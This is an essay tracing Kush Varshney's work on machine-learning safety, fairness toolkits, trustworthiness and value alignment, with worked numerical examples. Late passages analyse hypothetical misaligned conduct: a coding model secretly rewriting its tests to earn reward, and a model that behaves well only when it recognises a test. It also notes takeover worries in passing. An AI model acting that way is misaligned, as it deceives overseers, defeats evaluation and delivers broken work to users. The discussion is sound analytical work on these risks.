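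Bellamy and colleagues tried the algorithms on three public datasets. Adult has 45,222 census records, labeled by whether the person earns over $50,000. German Credit has 1,000 records of good and bad credit, and COMPAS has 6,167 records of whether defendants reoffended. The team split each dataset at random into 50% for training, 20% for choosing the cutoff and 30% for testing, and repeated this 25 times.

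On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimized pre-processing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification improved fairness considerably but greatly reduced accuracy, and the paper calls it "brittle". Two methods designed to equalize error rates across groups barely changed fairness or accuracy. The paper presents these results in charts, without a table of values, so they support little more than a rough ranking.

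The improvements were more mixed on COMPAS, though reweighing and reject option classification still did fairly well. On German Credit, the results varied much more from one split to the next because the test sets were small. A 30% test set from 1,000 records has 300 people. Suppose 60 of them are disadvantaged, with a true approval rate of 70%, and the advantaged group's rate is 85%. The true ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths. But the measured rate for 60 people has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a measured ratio of 0.75 or 0.89 would not be unusual.

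This makes fairness hard to use as a safety reserve, because a developer with a small dataset often can't tell whether a model is within the limit. The experiment also took its test cases from the same datasets as its training cases, so it can't show whether any of the corrections would still work after a distribution shift, the first problem Varshney raised in 2016.

### What practitioners did with it

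IBM knew that choosing among methods could confuse people. An early design for the toolkit's web demonstration asked visitors to pick a dataset, protected attributes and a metric. Even visitors who knew AI found this overwhelming, so the team reduced the first step to choosing a dataset. The release announcement also pointed users to guidance on choosing metrics and algorithms.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that began at Microsoft. The task was to predict which students needed extra tutoring. Most participants copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or protected attribute would imply. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to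 predicting a category because they saw that the toolkits supported this better.

Seven participants tried to make their models fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex, and none of them considered that other features might reveal the same information. The toolkits probably didn't cause this mistake, since participants made it while preparing their data. Deng and colleagues suggest that the software could warn against such mistakes.

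The sample was small. Every participant was new to fairness toolkits and had about half an hour to explore two of them, so the study itself may have caused some of the haste. But participants said they would work the same way in their jobs, and in an accompanying survey 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The closest thing to a reply from IBM is its own warning, reported by Deng and colleagues, that the toolkit suits only allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. Deciding who gets tutoring is an allocation problem, so the warning would probably have stopped few, if any, participants.

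### The four-fifths rule in law

A second criticism concerns the name "disparate impact", which the toolkit borrowed from US discrimination law. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain that federal agencies enforcing employment law use the four-fifths rule as a rough guide and generally treat failing it as evidence of disparate impact.

As the law stood in early 2022, a person bringing a disparate impact case had to choose a suitable comparison population, show a statistically meaningful difference and link it to the practice in question. The employer could then defend the practice as a business necessity. Watkins and colleagues conclude that failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

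The two approaches can easily give different results. An employer that hires three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67 and fails the rule, although hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer that selects 90% of 5,000 men and 85% of 5,000 women has a ratio of 0.94 and passes, although the gap is more than seven times its standard error and is almost certainly not due to chance.

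Watkins and colleagues found that a toolkit tutorial on medical spending describes a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as typically desirable for fairness, which applies an employment guideline to health care. The upper bound catches cases where the *disadvantaged* group gets favorable outcomes at more than 1.25 times the advantaged group's rate, and is not the 5/4 limit on harm. By February 2022, people had downloaded the toolkit more than 175,000 times. Fairlearn uses neither the legal name nor the threshold, but Watkins and colleagues describe a data scientist who, finding no threshold in Fairlearn, took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

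Bellamy and colleagues had conceded in 2018 that their metrics "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". That doesn't quite address the criticism that the ratio's name suggests legal protection. Renaming the ratio and removing its default threshold would resolve most of that criticism, since it still reasonably describes how far apart two groups' outcomes are.

The criticism also applies to Varshney's safety papers, because they took their example limits from the same four-fifths rule. An engineer can base a beam's safety factor on tests of when beams break, but nobody derived the four-fifths threshold, or its inverse, from evidence about how much unequal treatment it takes to harm people.

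### The other IBM toolkits

IBM later released toolkits that roughly match the other safety strategies. A biography on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, credits Varshney and colleagues with AI Explainability 360, Uncertainty Quantification 360 and AI FactSheets 360. Estimates of uncertainty can help a system fail safely by showing which cases to refer to a person. FactSheets are a procedural safeguard, in which the supplier of an AI service documents it for customers. The explainability toolkit is harder to classify. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) lists LIME and SHAP among its methods, and both explain a model's predictions after training. Varshney and Alemzadeh had said in 2017 that such explanations are not inherently safe design. By that standard, LIME and SHAP are closer to procedural safeguards, because they can help an auditor find a hazard but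 don't remove it.

### Upkeep and language models

In September 2020, LF AI (2020), a branch of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects, announced that IBM's fairness, explainability and robustness toolkits were joining it. Contributors kept adding to AI Fairness 360, and by 2025 its documentation listed 15 groups of bias-reduction methods, up from nine, and the toolkit had a version for the R programming language, according to project data collected by Ecosyste.ms.

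Official releases have since stalled. The release history in piwheels' *aif360* ends with version 0.6.1, from April 2024, and DepScope, which tracks software packages, still listed that version as the latest in May 2026. Some work continued after that release, since Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* records a code change in November 2025, along with 210 open issues. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of 62 fairness repositories. The toolkit had more than 2,700 stars on GitHub, which indicate interest but not how many organizations use it on real decisions.

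The toolkit is of limited use with language models. If a bank uses a language model to approve or reject loan applications, the toolkit can still compare approval rates between groups. If the model writes job references, the toolkit has no favorable label to count, and the bias may be in the choice of adjectives. According to the 2018 paper, developers could extend the design to unstructured data such as text, but separate packages, including *FairLangProc* (2025), have taken up much of that work.

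*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) presents a library with 33 metrics for language models. Some, like those in AI Fairness 360, need predictions, true answers and group membership. Others use information from inside the model, such as whether it gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one about another group. The library can also check test data for bias before anyone runs a model on it. The older toolkits do lack this feature, as Zhang and colleagues report, though they were promoting their own software.

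Reweighing and adversarial debiasing both require control over training, which a company that rents a language model over the internet usually doesn't have. It can only correct the model's outputs, and the toolkit's methods for doing that are designed for scores or yes-or-no labels, not paragraphs of text.

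## The 2022 textbook and the move to language models

Varshney's safety papers defined harm by what society considers costly, but did not explain how a developer would find out what that is. He took up the problem in a talk at an AI ethics event, asking whether safety and ethics are the same thing. Carnegie Council, a New York ethics nonprofit, published the talk, and its profile page *Kush R. Varshney* dates the transcript to May 17, 2018, four months before IBM released AI Fairness 360.

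### Writing values into the loss function

In the talk, Varshney presented safety as a single framework for everything a developer might want beyond accuracy, including fairness, readable models and open data. He proposed that developers elicit society's values and encode "all of the morality" in the loss function, though he said this would be hard and depend on context. The loss function for a spam filter, for example, should penalize hiding a message from your boss more than hiding an unimportant one.

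A loss function contains values even if nobody chose them deliberately. Suppose a lender considers a default four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. If *p* is the probability of repayment, approving the loan has the lower expected cost when

$$4(1-p) < 1\cdot p,\quad\text{that is, when } p>0.8$$

An advocate for borrowers might consider the two errors equally bad, which puts the cutoff at 0.5. An applicant with a 65% chance of repaying would get the loan under the advocate's loss function but not under the lender's. Averaging the two sets of costs gives a cutoff of about 0.71, so the applicant would still be denied, and someone would have to justify the choice to average.

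Some ethical questions don't fit the formula. The loss in the 2017 article depends on a person's features, the prediction and the true outcome. If two lenders make identical predictions about identical applicants, their losses are the same, even if one of them got its data by deception. Varshney ended the talk by repeating the question and asking whether he was "missing the boat". His writing over the next two years implied an answer by treating safety as one part of trustworthiness.

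### From safety to trust

In a 2019 essay for XRDS, a magazine for computing students, Varshney compared machine learning to processed food. In the 1870s, when some food companies were adding wood fiber to their products, Henry Heinz sold horseradish in clear glass and later opened his factory to visitors. Varshney likened training data to the ingredients, a readable model to the clear bottle, and a published fact sheet to the food label.

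Varshney thought the biggest problem in using machine learning was that the training data often don't match the desired distribution. He listed four kinds of distribution shift, shown here with invented medical examples:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features | More elderly patients arrive |
| Prior probability shift | How common each label is | An outbreak makes the disease more common |
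| Concept drift | The labels that go with given features | A new strain causes different symptoms |
| Confounding shift | The labels that go with a hidden common cause | Age affects both the test reading and the disease, and a vaccine for the elderly weakens its link to the disease |

The essay describes two other kinds of mismatch. An attacker can poison the data by adding a few carefully designed examples. The data can also accurately record an unjust world, in which case Varshney wanted the data to show "what could be" instead.

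*On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2020) divides trust into basic accuracy, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose, and assigns the first two to safety. Accuracy roughly corresponds to risk and reliability to epistemic uncertainty, the two parts of the 2016 definition. The paper treats distribution shift, poisoning and unfairness as one mathematical problem, in which a detector designed for one set of probabilities operates under another.

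For example, suppose a blood test gives healthy patients an average reading of 0 and sick patients an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and half the patients are sick. The best cutoff is 1, which misclassifies 16% of patients. At another hospital, the equipment reads one unit too high. The old cutoff flags half the healthy patients there and misses 2% of the sick ones, so the overall error rate is 26%. A cutoff of 2 would keep the error rate at 16%. The arithmetic is the same if an attacker caused the shift, or if readings run higher in a minority group.

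This shows the harm a mismatch does, but calculating that harm required knowing the distributions at both hospitals. Varshney described a harder case in 2016, in which nobody knows the distributions. Unfairness also fits poorly under epistemic uncertainty, because choosing the distribution that *ought* to exist is a value judgment that no missing fact would settle.

### The book

Manning, a publisher of programming books, began releasing draft chapters of *Trust in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2021) in February 2021 and expected to publish the book in spring 2022. It last updated the draft in August 2021 and later announced that it would not publish the book.

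Varshney released the book independently as *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. In April 2022, the host of ZenML's podcast episode *Trustworthy ML with Kush Varshney* (2022) recalled reading it when it came out for free several months earlier. Varshney told ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast from the Association for Computing Machinery, that he wanted people all over the world to have access to it. The PDF is free, and he set the paperback at $6.85, the lowest price Amazon allowed. It had sold nearly 1,000 copies by the time of the interview.

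Varshney, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives each chapter its own case, a fictionalized version of a project he had worked on. The draft's cases included a peer-to-peer lender called ThriveGuild and a résumé-screening service. The book's four attributes of trustworthiness come from management research on what makes people trustworthy. Varshney (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, a set of slides, sorts the technical topics like this:

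| Attribute | Topics |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
| Reliability | Robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attack, fairness |
| Openness | Explainability, communicating uncertainty, transparency, value alignment |
| Selflessness | Social good, empowering people |

The same slides use the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge to illustrate the first two attributes. The example of competence is his run on October 12, 2019, and the example of reliability is a list of 15 races, 13 of which he won.

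In the 2022 textbook, Varshney puts value alignment, which means getting a system to act on people's values, under openness. He sees it as communication from people to the machine, the reverse of explanation. In the 2018 talk, values were part of the loss function and therefore part of safety. If safety means only accuracy and reliability, a video site's model could count as safe because it accurately predicts, in all conditions, which clips will keep a depressed teenager watching. The original definition is better here because it starts from harm to people.

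### Safety as two kinds of uncertainty

In the draft's third chapter, *Safety*, the reader plays a data scientist at ThriveGuild who helps decide what a loan-approval system should do before anyone builds it. The chapter bases safety on harm, aleatoric uncertainty and risk, and epistemic uncertainty. It pairs aleatoric uncertainty with probability and epistemic uncertainty with possibility.

Suppose ThriveGuild knows that 5% of borrowers of a certain kind default. On a $10,000 loan with nothing recovered, the expected loss is $500. If it has never lent to seasonal farm workers, it might know only that their default rate is between 3% and 40%. The expected loss on the same loan is then between $300 and $4,000, and the lender has no basis for picking a figure within that range.

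Varshney's earlier complaint about systems that make only a few predictions had fit badly under epistemic uncertainty, but it fits under aleatoric uncertainty, which the chapter names. The chapter also describes safety as "minimizing two different types of uncertainty", which can't be literally right for the aleatoric kind. A borrower who is certain to default presents no uncertainty, while one with a 50% chance of defaulting presents the maximum, one bit. A lender should instead reduce the expected cost of harm, which is presumably why the chapter pairs aleatoric uncertainty with risk.

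According to Manning's description, the book also covers filter bubbles and deepfakes, which the safety papers had left out. In the 2018 talk, Varshney was still saying that data products such as news portals "are not safety issues". The safety chapter's outline mentions neither subject, so he may have come to see them as problems of trust but not of safety.

### What became of the four strategies

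The outline of the safety chapter has no section on the four engineering strategies, but Varshney kept using them. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (Varshney, 2022), slides from May of that year, gives an example of each. For inherently safe design, it is a rule for judging applicants for home equity credit, from a model that won a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The rule accepts an applicant who meets either set of conditions:

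| | Satisfactory accounts | Outside risk score | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 23 or more | 70 or more | 63% or less |
| Or | 22 or fewer | 76 or more | 78% or less |

Someone with 22 satisfactory accounts, a score of 76 and 70% of their credit in use passes. With one more satisfactory account, the same person fails, because the limit on credit use drops to 63%. Anyone can find this oddity in a minute by reading the rule, but it might go unnoticed for years in a neural network.

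The example of a safety reserve is crowd-counting software that reports the uncertainty of its count. Suppose a venue holds 1,000 people, and the software counts 950 with a standard deviation of 40. Staff who allow for two standard deviations would plan for 1,030 people and close the doors. Unlike the 2016 formulas, this margin leaves a gap between normal use and danger. For safe fail, a dermatologist takes over when a skin-disease model has low confidence. The procedural safeguard is IBM's FactSheets.

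Most of these examples rely on explanation, transparency or communicating uncertainty, which Varshney classifies under openness, the third attribute. Developers therefore achieve safety largely through openness, even though safety consists of the first two attributes.

The slides also describe a new way to certify a model *f*, which is to find its largest disagreement with a reference model *f*₀ that people already regard as safe, over a set of inputs *C*:

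$$\max_{x\in C}\,\big|f(x)-f_0(x)\big|$$

The measure can be computed exactly for decision trees. A tree gives one answer for each of its final branches, so if *f* has 8 final branches and *f*₀ has 5, at most 40 comparisons cover every possible input. For opaque models, developers can usually get only looser bounds. The measure captures the worst case, as Varshney had wanted since 2015, but its usefulness is limited by the quality of the reference model.

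Another result in the slides partly answers the objection that the safety formulas left out the doctor who uses the model. Varshney and colleagues proved that a person and a model together make fewer errors when the model outputs more than a yes or no. Suppose a model's weak warnings favor disease by 2 to 1, its strong ones by 20 to 1, and the two combined by about 3.6 to 1. A doctor whose own evidence is 3 to 1 against disease would act on every warning if the model output only "yes", but would correctly ignore the weak ones if it also output their strength. The proof assumes that the doctor combines the evidence perfectly, so it doesn't cover a doctor who has come to trust the model too much.

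### Detectors and local values

Varshney's research then shifted to language models. In a curriculum vitae from May, Varshney (2026) lists work on detecting harmful output, adapting models to particular values and the behavior of AI agents. One of the detectors is Granite Guardian, which IBM researchers presented in 2025. It checks both users' prompts and the model's answers.

Varshney told ACM ByteCast that language models can be toxic, invent facts, bully users or obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a text, and that tools built for yes-or-no predictions don't address these risks. Even defining an invented fact is difficult. Detectors make those tools usable again by labeling a paragraph harmful or harmless. Developers can then measure a detector's error rates, compare them across dialects, and send doubtful cases to a person.

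When harm is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, which would be expensive for people to review. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a July 2026 workshop paper that Varshney co-wrote, deals with the cost of such checks. Deferral is related to the reject option from 2016.

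Varshney's approach to values has moved away from the single loss function of 2018. He told ACM ByteCast that the limits on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude reflect what engineers at the companies that make them think is bad. He wants the people who deploy a model to supply their own laws, company policies or indigenous knowledge, in whatever form they already have them. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024) and *Contextual Value Alignment* (2025) are among the papers that continue this work. An AI and Faith profile of Varshney connects it to Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy.

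An early demonstration used the video game Pac-Man. IBM researchers treated "don't eat the ghosts" as the moral rule and wanted a program that would win without breaking it. One part of the program learned the rule from examples of people following it, and another learned to score points. A third part chose between them from moment to moment, and mostly followed the rule when a ghost had cornered Pac-Man near a power pellet.

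This avoids writing morality as a formula, but someone still decided that eating ghosts was wrong. Local control also helps a deployer whose values are bad. A lender could tell its chatbot to steer confused customers toward expensive loans, and the chatbot would be following local policy. Varshney expects such conflicts and says systems must deal with them, but he didn't say on ACM ByteCast whose values should take priority.

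### The 2016 definition and general-purpose models

The 2016 paper was about models that each do one job, and Varshney didn't apply its definition to chatbots in the interview. Any judgment about how well the definition fits chatbots is therefore someone else's inference.

Varshney's complaint about averages applies very well to language models. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day, of which 1,000 are about urgent medical symptoms. An update lowers the error rate on everything else by 0.1 percentage points and raises it on the medical questions by 10 points. The chatbot makes 999 fewer trivial errors a day, so its average improves, but 100 more people get bad medical advice. A loss that depended on the subject of each question, as Varshney proposed, could reveal this harm.

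Varshney considers the book's most important advice to be starting with the use case and asking whether anyone should build the system at all. This advice is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer builds it first and other people find the uses. The company that deploys the model can still ask the question, which is a good argument for Varshney's focus on deployers. But a hospital that rents a model can't redo the choices its developer made during training.

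The definition also assumes that society can attach a cost to each outcome, and the reserve formulas need a list of the conditions a model might encounter. Nobody can list everything a chatbot might write or what people might do with it, and detectors help only with harms that someone has already identified. Varshney saw a version of this problem in 2018, when he said that value alignment is the crux for self-driving cars and surgical robots because they have "humongous state spaces."

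Training is another source of danger. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has publicly warned of a high risk of an AI takeover. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. Suppose a coding model earns a point whenever a program passes its tests. If real fixes pass 80% of the time and secretly rewriting the tests always works, training will favor rewriting the tests. The measured loss will fall to zero while customers receive broken programs.

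Varshney anticipated part of this when he complained that loss functions are too abstract, since he was concerned with the gap between what a formula measures and what people care about. In a loan model, though, a poor loss mostly gives the wrong weight to errors. When a system can take many kinds of action, training also reinforces actions that raise the score without doing the job, so a measure that looked adequate before training can become inadequate once the system is optimized for it.

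The framing leaves out systems that pursue aims of their own. If a model makes no harmful errors in 10,000 random tests, a statistician can be about 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below 0.03%. That calculation fails if the model recognizes tests and behaves well only during them. The 2016 paper warns that test conditions may differ from real use, but only as an accident of how people collected the data. The XRDS essay adds outside attackers. Neither covers a mismatch that the model itself creates. Varshney's attribute of selflessness doesn't cover it either, because he uses the term for applying AI to good causes and making it available to everyone.

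Such a model would also weaken some of the safety strategies. The reject option requires confidence scores that reflect the model's actual uncertainty, and people cannot read billions of parameters the way they can read a credit rule. External safeguards, such as audits and access limits, rely less on the model behaving as intended.

Varshney's definition of safety is broader than the mathematics. It has always included reducing the possibility of unexpected harms, so it covers an AI takeover, which would be a severe harm of unknown probability. Yet in 2023 he told ACM ByteCast that he wanted the field to concentrate on harms people were already experiencing, such as bullying by chatbots, instead of risks to humanity's existence, because he thought working on present problems was the way to make progress. He has since worked on more distant problems too, co-writing *The Shepherd Test*, a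 paper about how superintelligent agents will balance care and control in dealing with weaker parties. AAAI, a major AI conference, included it in January 2026.
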